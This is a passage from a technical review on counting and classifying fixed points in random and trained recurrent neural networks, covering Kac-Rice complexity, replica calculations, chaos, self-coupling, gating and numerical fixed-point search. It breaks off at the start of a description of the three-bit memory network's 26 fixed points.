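where erf is the error function, an integral of the Gaussian curve. This is about a quarter of the 1.10 for unconnected two-state units. Still, 100 units would have about e^26, or 300 billion, fixed points on average. The limit exists because at very high gain each unit is either saturated, with an output near +1 or −1, or balanced close to the threshold between them. Raising g further then mostly rescales the activities without creating new fixed points.

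Pacco replaced tanh with a simpler function that is a straight line between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range. The high-gain limit is again 0.264, and in the most common fixed points about 44% of the units are on the straight part. Pacco suggests that the limit may be the same for any S-shaped function with the same maximum slope and saturation levels. Near onset, however, numerical solutions of the equations indicate that the complexity of this network grows as (g − 1)², rather than as (g − 1)³ as it does with tanh. The cubic growth therefore depends on how tanh bends near zero, and small changes to a model's units can greatly change the number of fixed points just above the threshold.

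These results undermine the proposed link with chaos:

| | Just above g = 1 | Exponent for g = 1.1, N = 1,000 | Very large g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, Wainrib and Touboul | (g − 1)² | 8.5 | grows as ln g |
| Complexity, Stubenrauch and colleagues | (2/3)⁴(g − 1)³ | 0.2 | levels off at 0.264 |
| Lyapunov exponent, as Pacco gives it | ½(g − 1)² | | grows as ln g |

The complexity and the Lyapunov exponent both become positive at g = 1, but they grow at different rates on both sides of the table. For this reason, Pacco rejects the conjectured link between them at high gain. With constant external input, they no longer become positive at the same gain. Stubenrauch and colleagues gave each unit its own random constant input and found that strong inputs raise the gain at which fixed points multiply. They also found a range of gains in which the network has exponentially many fixed points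 but its activity is not chaotic.

In the chaotic regime, the fixed points that Stubenrauch and colleagues count are unstable when N is large, so none of these numbers is a count of attractors.

### Average networks and typical networks

The Kac-Rice formula gives an average over networks, which can be far from the number in any network that someone is likely to build. Suppose that a random network has e^(3N) fixed points with probability e^(−N), and otherwise has e^N. The average is

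e^(−N) · e^(3N) + (1 − e^(−N)) · e^N ≈ e^(2N)

With N = 10, almost every network has 22,000 fixed points, but the average is nearly 500 million because about one network in 22,000 is of the rare kind, with far more fixed points. A researcher who examined a hundred such networks would probably never see a rare one and conclude that the formula was wrong.

Physicists therefore distinguish two growth rates, the annealed complexity (1/N) ln E[𝒩] and the quenched complexity (1/N) E[ln 𝒩], where 𝒩 is the number of fixed points and N is large. Taking the logarithm before averaging stops a few enormous values of 𝒩 from dominating the average. In the example, the annealed complexity is 2, but the quenched complexity is 1, which is the growth rate for a typical network.

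The annealed value is at least as large as the quenched one, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithm. *The high-d landscapes paradigm* (2022), a review of such counts, notes that the average of an exponentially fluctuating quantity is generally much larger than its typical value, and that the gap remains as N grows.

Both curves compared above are annealed, so Stubenrauch and colleagues' result is, strictly, only an upper limit on the typical number of fixed points. They expect the limit to be fairly tight because their computer search of individual networks agreed with the average.

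### The replica method

The quenched complexity is harder to calculate, because the Kac-Rice formula gives averages of 𝒩 and not of its logarithm. The replica method gets around this with the identity

ln 𝒩 = limit of (𝒩ⁿ − 1)/n as n approaches 0

For a whole number n, the average of 𝒩ⁿ is the average number of ordered n-tuples of fixed points in the same network, such as ordered pairs when n = 2. The Kac-Rice formula extends to this average by requiring the velocity to be zero at n states, called replicas, simultaneously. *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos* (2025) notes that setting n = 1 gives the annealed complexity. According to *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), the method also works for equations without an energy function, such as those of asymmetric networks.

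Pacco describes the calculation in four steps:

1. Write the average of 𝒩ⁿ as an integral over n replicas, treating n as a whole number.
2. Replace the replicas by their overlaps, which measure how similar each pair of states is. The integral over n × N activities becomes an integral over a small table of overlaps.
3. Assume a pattern for this table and find the overlaps that contribute most when N is large. The simplest assumption, replica symmetry, is that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap.
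4. Treat the resulting formula as valid for any n, and let n approach 0.

Steps 3 and 4 are not rigorous, and the example with rare networks shows how they can go wrong. In that example, the average of 𝒩ⁿ is approximately e^((3n−1)N) + e^(nN). The first term comes from the rare networks and is much larger when n is a positive whole number. The second term is larger when n is below ½, and it gives the correct typical rate of 1 as n approaches 0. Someone who worked out only the dominant term for whole numbers and then set n = 0 would get e^(−N), but the average of 𝒩⁰ must be 1, since any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. Choosing the right pattern of overlaps is meant to prevent this mistake, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

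Pacco did the replica calculation for the network with straight-line units, assuming replica symmetry. When the weights have an average of zero, the overlap between different fixed points is zero and the quenched and annealed complexities are equal. If fixed points are unrelated, the average number of pairs is roughly the square of the average number of fixed points, so rare networks with far more fixed points than the rest can do little to raise the average. Pacco notes that a direct calculation for n = 2 could be the basis of a proof. When the weights have a positive average, the two complexities can differ.

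### Why trained weights are different

All these calculations assume that the weights are drawn from a known random distribution. The distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian. Wainrib and Touboul point out that the circular law holds for many kinds of independent weights, but that it can fail when the weights are correlated or have a nonzero average, as in models of the brain where each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets.

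Training produces correlated weights because each adjustment depends on the activity of many units and on the error of the whole network. The velocities of different units at a given state are then no longer independent, and the eigenvalues of the weight matrix may not fill a disc evenly. Researchers can extend the theory to some kinds of structure, such as partly symmetric weights, but they have to specify the structure in advance. Nobody knows the distribution of weights that training produces well enough to put it into the integral.

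Averaging over random networks makes the Kac-Rice integral possible to calculate. Without the average, the integral is still correct for a single trained network with isolated fixed points, but it is of little practical use. Evaluating it requires finding every point in N-dimensional space where the velocity is zero, which is the original problem.

Even a correct average over untrained networks could be a poor estimate for trained ones, because training selects networks for what they do. In the example above, training on a task that requires very many fixed points might produce one of the rare networks with e^(3N) of them. Both the average of e^(2N) and the typical count of e^N would then be far too low.

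The calculations also give only the exponential growth rate for large N. A complexity of zero could mean one fixed point, 26 (as in the three-bit memory network that Sussillo and Barak trained), or a number that grows as N². These differences matter for many trained networks.

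## Are the counted fixed points attractors?

Once the activity of a standard large random network, with independent weights and tanh units, is chaotic, the network has exponentially many fixed points, but all of them are unstable, so none is an attractor and the activity never comes to rest. The only attractor the theory finds is chaotic. Some random models with partly symmetric interactions do have exponentially many stable fixed points, even though their activity stays chaotic from random starting states.

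### Why no fixed point is stable

When N is large, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point of the tanh network lie in a disc centred on −1 in the complex plane, with radius

R = g · √(average of tanh′(x_i)² over the units)

If R is below 1, every eigenvalue has a negative real part and the fixed point is stable. If R is above 1, part of the disc lies in the unstable region, and the number of unstable directions is proportional to N.

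At the origin, R equals g. Farther out, the slopes of tanh are smaller and the disc shrinks, so a fixed point far enough from the origin would be stable. But Stubenrauch and colleagues calculated that R is above 1 for typical fixed points throughout the chaotic regime.

This leaves open whether a few unusual fixed points are stable. Even if only a fraction e^(−bN) of the e^(cN) fixed points were stable, there would still be many stable ones if b is smaller than c. Just above the onset of chaos, we can rule this out. With ε = g − 1 and q the average of x_i², as before, the radius is about 1 + ε − q, so a stable fixed point needs q larger than ε. The growth rate (4/3)q²(ε − q) holds only for q below ε. Above ε, the determinant in the Kac-Rice integral no longer contributes to growth, and the rate is about −(q − ε)². The expected number of stable fixed points therefore shrinks exponentially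 with N, and a large network almost certainly has none.

At the most common distance from the origin, where q = 2ε/3, the radius is about 1 + ε/3. For g = 1.1, fewer than 0.5% of the eigenvalues have positive real parts, so a typical fixed point of a 1,000-unit network has fewer than five unstable directions.

All of this assumes that N is large. In a network of 100 units the disc does not have a sharp edge, and small networks can also settle into periodic oscillations, which Pacco notes do not occur in large ones.

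### What the activity does instead

To describe the activity itself, physicists use dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the N coupled equations with an equation for one representative unit. The unit's input is a sum of many small contributions with random weights, so in a large network it behaves like Gaussian noise. The statistics of this noise depend on the activity of the other units, which behave like the representative unit. The calculation has to be self-consistent:

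1. Assume how strongly a unit's activity at one moment correlates with its activity a time τ later.
2. Work out the statistics of the noise that such units would produce together.
3. Work out how a unit responds to this noise.
4. Require the response to have the correlation assumed at the start.

If the correlation stays constant as τ grows, the network has settled at a fixed point. If it falls, the activity keeps fluctuating. Without external input, the tanh network settles at a fixed point when the gain g is below 1 and fluctuates chaotically when g is above 1.

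The theory is exact for infinitely large networks, but its equations are usually too hard to solve by hand. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (Yang, La Camera and Mongillo, 2025) describes counting equilibria as partly an attempt to get around this difficulty, in the hope of learning about the dynamics from the number and stability of the equilibria alone.

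Some random systems have more than one attractor. In *High-dimensional random dynamical systems*, Fournier and Urbani (2025) studied a related class of models that can have chaotic, periodic and fixed-point attractors, and found conditions under which attractors coexist.

### Separate shells

In a large tanh network, q hardly varies along a trajectory or from one fixed point to another. The trajectories therefore lie on a thin spherical shell around the origin, and the fixed points lie on another. Stubenrauch and colleagues found that the shell of fixed points always has the smaller radius and that the overlap between the two shells vanishes as N grows.

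Just above the onset of chaos, the fixed points are at q = 2ε/3 and the trajectories are at about q = ε, so the shell of fixed points has about 82% of the radius of the shell of trajectories. The trajectories are further out because chaotic activity is slow near onset. Each unit's activity therefore stays close to its input, which is possible with typical weights only near q = ε. Most fixed points are closer in because tanh is steeper there, so the velocity can cross zero more often.

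This separation seems to contradict Wainrib and Touboul's suggestion that the activity wanders among the fixed points, approaching each one along its stable directions and leaving along its unstable ones.

Stubenrauch and colleagues tested this picture in networks of 100 units at g = 5. For points along a trajectory, they linearised the equations around the nearest fixed point they had found and used the result to predict the velocity. The predicted and actual velocities had a correlation of about 0.5, so the nearest fixed point accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in velocity. The search may have missed some fixed points, so the actual nearest one could be closer.

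They then linearised at artificial points to see what limits the prediction. The velocity prediction stayed accurate when they moved the points straight towards or away from the origin, but soon became useless when they rotated the points around it. The gap between the shells therefore matters little, and most of the error comes from the difference in direction. Trajectories are still closer in angle to fixed points than random points with the same statistics are.

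Trajectories can come this close because almost all directions at a fixed point are attracting. If we push the state away from a fixed point in a random direction, the distance at first shrinks at a rate of about 1 per unit of time. Meanwhile, the small part of the push along unstable directions grows and eventually carries the state away. Stubenrauch and colleagues call the fixed points "landmarks" and propose describing a trajectory by the sequence of fixed points it passes, though with a correlation of 0.5 such a description would be rough.

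### A network whose equilibria cluster

Yang and colleagues studied a model that is closer to a circuit in the cortex. Its units are threshold-linear: their firing rate is zero when their state x is negative and equal to x when it is positive. The states follow

dx_i/dt = −x_i + √N + (1/√N) Σ_j w_ij max(0, x_j)

where the weights w_ij are independent Gaussian numbers with mean −1 and standard deviation σ. The external input √N excites every unit, while the connections are inhibitory on average. The two almost cancel, which keeps the average firing rate close to 1. The spread of the weights, σ, plays the role that g plays in the tanh network.

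Below σ = √2, the network has one equilibrium, which is stable. Above √2, its activity is chaotic and it has exponentially many equilibria, all of them saddles. At σ = 2.5, fewer than 4% of the directions at a typical equilibrium are unstable. The threshold depends on how many units are active, because only active units pass on a disturbance. If a fraction f of the units is active, most of the relevant eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√f around −1. At σ = √2, half the units are active at the network's equilibrium, so the radius is 1 and the disc reaches zero, where stability is lost.

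Yang and colleagues calculated the average number of equilibria and, using the replica method, the number in a typical network. Above √2 the average is exponentially larger than the typical number, although the two growth rates differ only slightly over the range they explored. The average also gives too much weight to equilibria with more active units, which have more unstable directions. Even the average count is exponentially large only for unstable equilibria, so rare networks do not add any stable ones.

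The two growth rates were equal in Pacco's network with zero-average weights, where different fixed points are unrelated. Here the firing rates are non-negative and average about 1, so any two equilibria are somewhat similar.

The calculation assumes that the eigenvalues at an equilibrium have the same distribution as at a state unrelated to the weights. To test this, Yang and colleagues used Newton's method to search for equilibria in sample networks of up to 200 units, with 50 networks for each size and value of σ. With threshold-linear units, the equations are linear once we know which units are active, so the researchers could tell a true equilibrium from a place where the algorithm had stalled. The growth rate agreed fairly well with the theory, and the eigenvalue distribution very well.

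They also found that the vectors of firing rates at equilibria with the same fraction of active units point in similar directions. These vectors fit inside a smaller cap on a sphere than random vectors with the same fraction of active units and the same mean and variance. All equilibria of a network share the same random weights, so a unit that fires strongly at one equilibrium tends to do so at others.

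The chaotic attractor lies inside the region that the equilibria occupy. For σ up to 4, its dimension is less than 4% of the number of units, or under 40 for a network of 1,000 units. La Camera suggests in *Equilibrium Geometry and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Recurrent Neural Networks* that the arrangement of the equilibria helps explain why relatively few collective patterns can dominate the chaotic activity.

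An attractor inside the region of the equilibria is compatible with the separate shells of the tanh network. The region includes equilibria at unusual distances from the origin, whereas the inner shell contains only the most numerous kind. When Yang and colleagues compared the attractor with the most numerous equilibria alone, they found it further from the origin, as in the tanh network.

In the threshold-linear network, average inhibition and a common input give all the equilibria a shared direction. The tanh network has no average inhibition or common input, so its fixed points have no shared direction to cluster around.

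### Does the number of fixed points track chaos?

Wainrib and Touboul conjectured a deep link between the number of fixed points and the strength of chaos, but their conjecture relied on a growth rate that later work corrected. It could still hold in another form. Testing it properly requires a model in which both the fixed points and the chaotic activity can be calculated, and *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos* provides one.

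In the simplest version of this model, unit i follows

dx_i/dt = −(q − γ)x_i + f_i(x) + J·m

Here q is the average squared activity, m is the average activity and γ is a positive constant. The first term keeps the activity from growing without limit. The random force f_i is quadratic in the activities and has strength g, and J (now a single number) measures how strongly the average activity acts on every unit. The model has no reciprocity, meaning that one unit's influence on another is unrelated to the influence in the other direction.

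With g = 1 and γ = 0.5, the network's activity is chaotic with a zero average at J = 1, is chaotic around a nonzero average at J = 3.5, and settles at a stable fixed point at J = 6. In all three cases it has about 2^(N/2) unstable equilibria with zero average activity, which is more than 10^30 for N = 200 units. We therefore can't predict from the total number of equilibria whether the network will settle.

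The conjecture might hold better if we considered only the equilibria near the trajectories. At J = 1 the network has exponentially many equilibria with q between about 0.07 and 3.7, and the most common value is 0.5. These equilibria would be stable only if q were above 4.9. The mean-field solution puts the trajectories at q = 2.2, which is neither where equilibria are most common nor where they are least unstable.

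The trajectories do not stay long at equilibria either. A unit's activity typically has a magnitude of about 1.5 and changes at a rate of about 1.8 per unit of time.

At J = 3.5 the trajectories have q = 4 and an average activity of 1.22, compared with 1.18 for typical equilibria with the same q. The overlap between two states at widely separated times is 2.6, compared with 2.1 for two such equilibria. These differences are fairly small but real, because both the mean-field theory and the count are meant to be exact in large networks.

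Pacco also compared the number of equilibria with the largest Lyapunov exponent near the onset of chaos. With γ = 0, chaos begins when J falls below 4g². If J is a small fraction δ below that value, the growth rate of the number of equilibria near the attractor is about δ²/4 and the Lyapunov exponent is about (5/4)g²δ, so the growth rate approaches zero faster than the exponent as δ shrinks.

This failure is telling because it occurs near onset. In *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks*, Sherf, Tang and colleagues (2025) expect the link to be strongest there, where the shells of fixed points and trajectories lie close together, and weaker at higher gains.

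Pacco found that, in the chaotic regime with zero average activity, the number of equilibria at the trajectories' distance from the origin grows at the same rate, about 0.18 per unit, whatever the values of g and γ. Pacco first took this as evidence of a hidden connection between the equilibria and the trajectories, but the pattern does not hold in the tanh-like network that the thesis also studies, so it is probably a peculiarity of the quadratic force.

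Exponentially many fixed points can also appear before chaos begins, as Stubenrauch and colleagues found for the tanh network under strong constant input. Pacco showed how this can happen in a model where the random force has a linear and a quadratic part, and a constant μ sets how strongly each unit's activity decays. With μ = 1.5, the origin is stable until g reaches 1.5, but exponentially many unstable equilibria exist once g exceeds about 1.27. A gap separates them from the origin, so a network that starts near the origin returns to it without coming near them. When μ is at most 2/3, there is no gap and the equilibria appear exactly when chaos starts.

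Changing the symmetry of the weights also breaks the link between complexity and the Lyapunov exponent. Sherf and colleagues found that the exponent falls under strong antisymmetry while their estimate of the complexity keeps rising. *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems with tunable non-reciprocity* (2026) reports that the exponent both rises and falls as non-reciprocity varies.

### When fixed points are informative

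Fixed points are most useful for predicting where a network will settle. In the solvable model at J = 6, the Kac-Rice calculation gives two stable fixed points, one with positive average activity and one with negative. Their average squared activity is 6.5 and their average activity is ±2.04, exactly as in the mean-field solution. The calculation also gives the exact threshold (J ≈ 4.45) below which these fixed points become unstable and chaos begins.

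The number of equilibria predicts the dynamics less reliably once the network is chaotic. Unstable equilibria with nonzero average activity first become exponentially numerous at J = 1.51, but the average activity of the chaotic trajectories becomes nonzero only at J = 1.72. Using the first value to predict the second would underestimate it by about 12%.

Equilibria can still set limits on chaotic activity. In the threshold-linear network, Yang and colleagues found that the fraction of directions in which nearby trajectories separate (those with positive Lyapunov exponents) is no larger than the fraction of unstable directions at a typical equilibrium. If fewer than 4% of directions are unstable there, nearby trajectories can separate in fewer than 4% of directions. The number of equilibria doesn't affect this limit, which depends on their stability.

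These results don't imply that a trained network's fixed points are unstable. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network has 8 stable fixed points because its task requires them. But a long list of fixed points may include no attractors, as in the random networks, so researchers have to check the Jacobian at each one. If all the fixed points are unstable, researchers can identify the attractors only by simulating the network's activity.

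Simulations that start only from random states can also miss all of a network's stable equilibria. In a version of the solvable model with a fixed q, part of the random force comes from an energy function, which makes the interactions partly reciprocal. When that part is above about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network has exponentially many stable equilibria, but its activity remains chaotic from random starting states. Pacco cites earlier work in which a network that started at low energy did get stuck in a stable equilibrium.

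*Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex systems* (Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine, Le Doussal and Ros, 2026) reports the same combination in a broader class of random force fields. With enough reciprocity, a typical system has exponentially many stable equilibria, but unstable ones outnumber them exponentially. It is not known whether the stable equilibria eventually suppress the chaos.

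## Which kinds of connection give a network many stable states?

Connections that form positive feedback loops tend to create stable states. A unit can reinforce its own activity directly, by exciting itself, or through a partner, when the two units excite each other or inhibit each other. Gates, which multiply signals instead of adding them, can instead make so many directions in state space nearly neutral that the network no longer has a meaningful number of stable states.

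### Reciprocal connections

Take two units that act on each other with weights a and b:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a tanh(x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b tanh(x₁)

If both weights are 2, the origin is a saddle and there are two attractors, (1.915, 1.915) and its negative. Each unit's activity supports the other's. If a is 2 and b is −2, the origin is the only fixed point, and it is stable. A rise in x₁ lowers x₂, which pushes x₁ back down. The pair has one attractor whenever the weights have opposite signs, no matter how large they are.

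Sherf and colleagues varied the mix of such pairs in the random tanh network by changing τ, the correlation between the weight from unit i to unit j and the weight from j to i. The weights are symmetric at τ = 1, independent at τ = 0, and antisymmetric (equal in size but opposite in sign) at τ = −1. A unit influences itself through its partners with a total strength of about τg², where g is the gain.

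The eigenvalues of the weight matrix then fill an ellipse instead of a disc. It extends to g(1 + τ) along the real axis and to g(1 − τ) along the imaginary axis, so the origin becomes unstable when g(1 + τ), the effective gain, exceeds 1. Just above this threshold, Sherf and colleagues give the complexity as

c = 1/(2g²(1 + τ)) − ½ + ln g

At a given effective gain c falls as τ rises, which suggests that symmetry removes fixed points and antisymmetry adds them.

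However, like Wainrib and Touboul's formula for τ = 0, c includes only the determinant at the origin and leaves out the density factor in the Kac-Rice integral. For positive τ the result is impossible. At the threshold with τ = 0.5, for example, c is −0.16, which implies that a million networks of 100 units would have, on average, fewer than one fixed point in total, but every network has a fixed point at the origin. Sherf and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not describe the true complexity for positive τ.

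The formula is doubtful for negative τ too. Sherf and colleagues show that a large network has only one fixed point while the effective gain is below 1. Yet at τ = −0.5, just below the threshold, the determinant at the origin grows exponentially with network size, at a rate of about 0.44 per unit, because the ellipse is tall and many eigenvalues lie far from 1. The density factor must cancel this growth to leave a single fixed point. Without that factor, a 100-unit network seems to jump from one fixed point to about 10^19 as it crosses the threshold.

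Sherf and colleagues simulated 200 networks of 2,000 units at an effective gain of 1.4, and the results don't depend on the formula. As τ rose from about −0.7 towards 1, the largest Lyapunov exponent fell, and so did the dimensionality of the activity, a measure of how many independent patterns it combines. More symmetric connections therefore made the activity less chaotic and simpler.

Below τ = −0.7, both measures drop again while c keeps rising. To hold the effective gain at 1.4, g has to be 4.7 at τ = −0.7 and 14 at τ = −0.9. Such strong weights push many units into the flat parts of tanh, where they hardly pass on disturbances. Given the doubts about c, we can't infer from this mismatch how the true number of fixed points relates to chaos.

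### Fewer fixed points, more attractors

Symmetry can increase the number of attractors even if it reduces the number of fixed points. This is because fully symmetric networks always settle, while large chaotic networks with independent weights have no stable fixed points.

Sherf and colleagues also ran 3,000 smaller networks of 700 units at each of several values of τ, with an effective gain of 1.2. At τ = 1, 2,960 of them reached a stable fixed point in the time allowed, compared with only 740 at τ = 0. The other 40 networks at τ = 1 presumably needed longer. The count at τ = 0 is still higher than the theory for very large networks allows, but in a network of this size close to the threshold, a fixed point can by chance have no unstable directions.

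Among the networks that settled, those with more symmetry took shorter paths through state space. Sherf and colleagues use path length as a stand-in for the number of fixed points, which are hard to count near the threshold. They note that the shapes of the basins also affect path length, so the evidence is indirect.

The effect of partial symmetry is less clear. *Glassy phase in dynamically balanced networks*, a talk abstract in World Wide's *Fixed Points*, describes networks of inhibitory units with strongly varying weights. Their activity is chaotic when the symmetry is zero or negative, but when it is positive they have many marginally stable fixed points and activity relaxes slowly among them. At a marginally stable point, some disturbances neither grow nor shrink appreciably. In Pacco's model with a fixed average squared activity, however, activity from random starting states stayed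 chaotic even with strong reciprocity. How much symmetry a network needs to settle therefore depends on the model.

### Self-connections

A connection from a unit to itself produces stable states even when all other weights are independent. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, a master's thesis, counted the fixed points of such a network exactly in the limit of many units. Each unit has a state s_i of +1 or −1 and updates to the sign of

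J_D s_i + Σ_{j≠i} J_ij s_j

The self-coupling J_D is the same for every unit. The other weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/N.

To count the fixed points, choose any state. The input to unit i from the other units is Gaussian with variance close to 1, and the unit changes only if this input opposes its current state by more than J_D. It therefore stays as it is with probability Φ(J_D), the area under the standard Gaussian curve to the left of J_D. Different units have independent incoming weights, so all N stay as they are with probability Φ(J_D)^N. Since there are 2^N states,

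expected number of fixed points = [2Φ(J_D)]^N

Without self-coupling, Φ is ½ and the network has one fixed point on average. As J_D grows, Φ approaches 1 and almost every state becomes fixed, so the complexity, ln[2Φ(J_D)], rises from 0 to ln 2. A modest self-coupling of J_D = 0.28 gives a complexity of 0.199, which matches the rate at which the number of energy minima grows with network size in a fully symmetric random network without self-coupling.

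The formula holds for typical networks as well as for the average. In *Dynamical Learning in Deep Asymmetric Recurrent Neural Networks*, Badalotti, Baldassi and colleagues (2025) calculated that the average number of pairs of fixed points grows at exactly twice the rate of the average number of fixed points, so rare networks do not distort the average.

Most of these fixed points are not attractors. The smallest disturbance in a network of two-state units is to flip one unit, which changes the input to every other unit by about 2/√N. At a typical fixed point, many units are within this distance of flipping. For N = 1,000 and J_D = 0.1, a rough estimate is that one flip makes about 19 other units flip at the next step, and those flips cause more. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions and Modern Artificial Neural Networks* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) describes typical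 fixed points as isolated and unstable.

### Dense clusters

This network has stable fixed points, but they are too rare to affect the total. They occur in dense clusters. To detect them, Scardecchia, Badalotti and colleagues gave extra weight to fixed points with many others nearby and calculated how the number of neighbours changes with distance.

When J_D is very small, the number of neighbours peaks at a distance below 0.1% of the units and then falls. The clusters are narrow, with wide gaps between them. Above a critical J_D, the number of neighbours keeps rising with distance, which indicates that the clusters have joined into large connected regions. Scardecchia puts the critical value slightly below 0.1, and Badalotti and colleagues at about 0.07. Both values rely on the replica method and an assumed pattern of overlaps, so they are less certain than the formula for the total.

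Badalotti and colleagues disturbed fixed points in a connected cluster by flipping a large fraction of the units. The network typically settled at another fixed point that differed from the original in only a few percent of the units. A single fixed point in such a cluster may therefore not be an attractor, and the cluster as a whole behaves more like one. As with a ring of fixed points, we could count the cluster as one attractor or as exponentially many stable states.

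Links between networks can replace the self-connections. Badalotti and colleagues joined two of these networks by connecting each unit to its counterpart in the other, in both directions, with a positive weight λ. Each unit and its counterpart then reinforce each other, as in the two-unit example with equal weights. Without self-coupling, the connected cluster appears when λ reaches about 0.45.

### Stable states that the network never reaches

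The clusters become connected well before the network's own activity can find them:

| Self-coupling J_D | Complexity | Rare stable fixed points | What reaches a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | narrow, separate clusters | neither method that Scardecchia tried |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | connected clusters | specialised search algorithms |
| 1 | 0.52 | connected clusters | the network's own updates |

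Scardecchia looked for fixed points by letting the network run, updating one unit at a time, and by using focusing belief propagation, a search algorithm that favours regions with many solutions. Neither method found a fixed point when J_D was below the critical value of about 0.1. Above it, the search algorithm found them, but the network's own activity stayed chaotic until J_D passed a second threshold, which rises slowly with the size of the network and was around 0.75 for about 10,000 units.

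Badalotti and colleagues updated all the units at once and found a similar threshold of about 0.8. In their large networks a related search algorithm worked only down to about 0.35, and another method needed at least 0.5. So it is unclear whether any practical method can find the fixed points as soon as the clusters connect. Zecchina and Perrupato say that throughout the range from 0.1 to 0.8, efficient algorithms can find stable states but the simple dynamics are chaotic.

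A network with strong enough self-coupling is almost certain to settle, because nearly every state is stable. At J_D = √(2 ln N), about 4.3 for 10,000 units, hardly any unit receives an input strong enough to flip it. The simulated networks settled at far lower values of J_D, so they moved to a stable state instead of staying where they started.

At J_D = 0.5, the formula gives a network of 10,000 units about 10^1,408 fixed points, but the network's activity stays chaotic when it starts from a random state. The basins of the stable states together cover too small a share of state space for a random start to land in one.

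A different starting state or a temporary input could still take the network into one of these basins. Badalotti and colleagues use temporary inputs for learning. They use an image and its correct label to push the network towards a fixed point, remove the label, and then adjust the weights to stabilise the state that remains. In a classification task, accuracy was poor at low J_D and rose suddenly as J_D increased. The same jump occurred in networks with symmetric initial weights, which have an energy function even without self-coupling. Self-coupling must therefore do more than help the network settle, and Badalotti and colleagues attribute the benefit to the arrangement of the fixed points.

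### Update gates

Many recurrent networks in machine learning contain gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its own activity and multiplies by some other signal. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, added two kinds of gate to a random tanh network. In simplified notation, and without external input, the activity h_i of unit i follows

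dh_i/dt = u_i [−h_i + Σ_j J_ij r_j tanh(g h_j)]

The update gate u_i controls how fast unit i changes, and the output gate r_j controls how strongly unit j affects the others.

An update gate that never closes completely cannot create or remove a fixed point. Since u_i is always above zero, the activity stands still only where the bracket is zero, a condition that does not contain u_i. But the gate does affect speed. A unit with a gate value of 0.001 moves a thousand times more slowly than one with an open gate, so in a simulation of 100 time units it would seem to be at rest almost anywhere.

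Krishnamurthy and colleagues made the update gates increasingly switch-like, so that each was almost fully open or shut. Without biases, about half of the gates are shut at any time, and each shut gate adds an eigenvalue close to zero to the Jacobian. Disturbances along the corresponding eigenvectors barely grow or decay. If the other eigenvalues are all well below zero, the network is marginally stable.

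With perfectly switch-like update gates and every output gate held at ½, this happens for gains between 2 and about 6.2. The origin becomes unstable at 2 instead of 1 because the output gates halve every signal. A unit whose update gate is completely shut can keep any value, so the network has continuous sets of fixed points, which the Kac-Rice formula can't count. If the gates are slightly less sharp, separate fixed points still exist in principle, but activity between them changes so slowly that their number is a poor guide to what the network can remember.

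Krishnamurthy and colleagues demonstrated this memory in a network with sharp gates and a gain of 3. They applied an input along one of the slow directions for 10 time units. Stronger inputs moved the state further, and it stayed near its new position long after the input ended. The effect of an input not aligned with the slow directions soon faded. The network could therefore store a continuous quantity for a while, although it was technically unstable and would eventually lose it.

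The two-unit example at the start needed exactly matched weights to produce a line of fixed points. In gated networks, the slow directions appear even with random weights, and over a wide range of gains. The theory covers only random weights, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that other researchers have seen similar behaviour in trained gated networks.

### Output gates

Output gates can also add fixed points without changing where the network's activity ends up. If the gain is between √2 and 2, the origin is stable. Making the output gates more sensitive to the network's activity then creates exponentially many unstable fixed points, but at first these only briefly divert the activity before it returns to the origin.

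When the gain is above about 1.63, making the gates still more sensitive produces chaotic activity, while the origin remains stable. A finite network eventually settles at the origin, but larger networks take longer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expect the fraction of state space that leads to the origin to shrink to zero as the network grows, so a very large network would never reach it from a random start. A constant input can also make a resting network chaotic if it is near this transition, whereas input usually suppresses chaos in random networks without gates.

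## How are the fixed points of one trained network found?

Training fixes a network's weights, so its fixed points are the solutions of one particular set of equations, which researchers search for numerically. The simplest method is to run the network until its activity stops changing, but this finds only stable fixed points. Running the equations backwards in time finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because activity near a saddle moves away from it whether time runs forwards or backwards.

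### Minimising the speed

Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimisation problem, which treats stable and unstable points alike. For a network dx/dt = F(x), they define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the activity. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. The search has five steps:

1. Run the network on its task and pick random states from the recorded activity.
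2. From each of these states, change the activities (not the weights) so that q falls, until it stops falling.
3. Accept the result as a fixed point if q is practically zero.
4. Merge results that are copies of the same point.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each point and count the eigenvalues with positive real parts. These are the unstable directions.

Minimising q can find unstable fixed points, as in the single unit with w = 2. The unit's activity moves away from the fixed point at zero, but minimising q = ½(−x + 2 tanh(x))² leads to that point from any start between −0.88 and 0.88. From starts farther out, it leads to 1.915 or −1.915.

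The minimisation can also stop at a slow point. With a constant input of 0.54, the unit has only its upper fixed point, but q has another local minimum of about 0.000026 at x = −0.88. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost. A search that accepted any q below 0.0001 would wrongly count it as a fixed point, so the threshold has to be strict. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ for a similar quantity. Even a strict threshold can leave doubt. In the network that averages its last two inputs, Sussillo and Barak found two points with q around 10⁻²¹ and conceded that these might be ghosts, though at such low speeds the difference has no practical effect.

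### The three-bit memory

Their best-known example is a network of 1,000 tanh units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1. The matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse regardless of the other two inputs, so the network must store one of eight combinations of signs. Engineers call such a device a three-bit flip-flop. Training adjusted only the output weights, but this also changed the network's dynamics because the outputs feed back into it.

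Sussillo and Barak switched the input off and started the minimisation from 600 states, taken from activity that covered every transition between memories. This search produced the 26 fixed points mentioned earlier:

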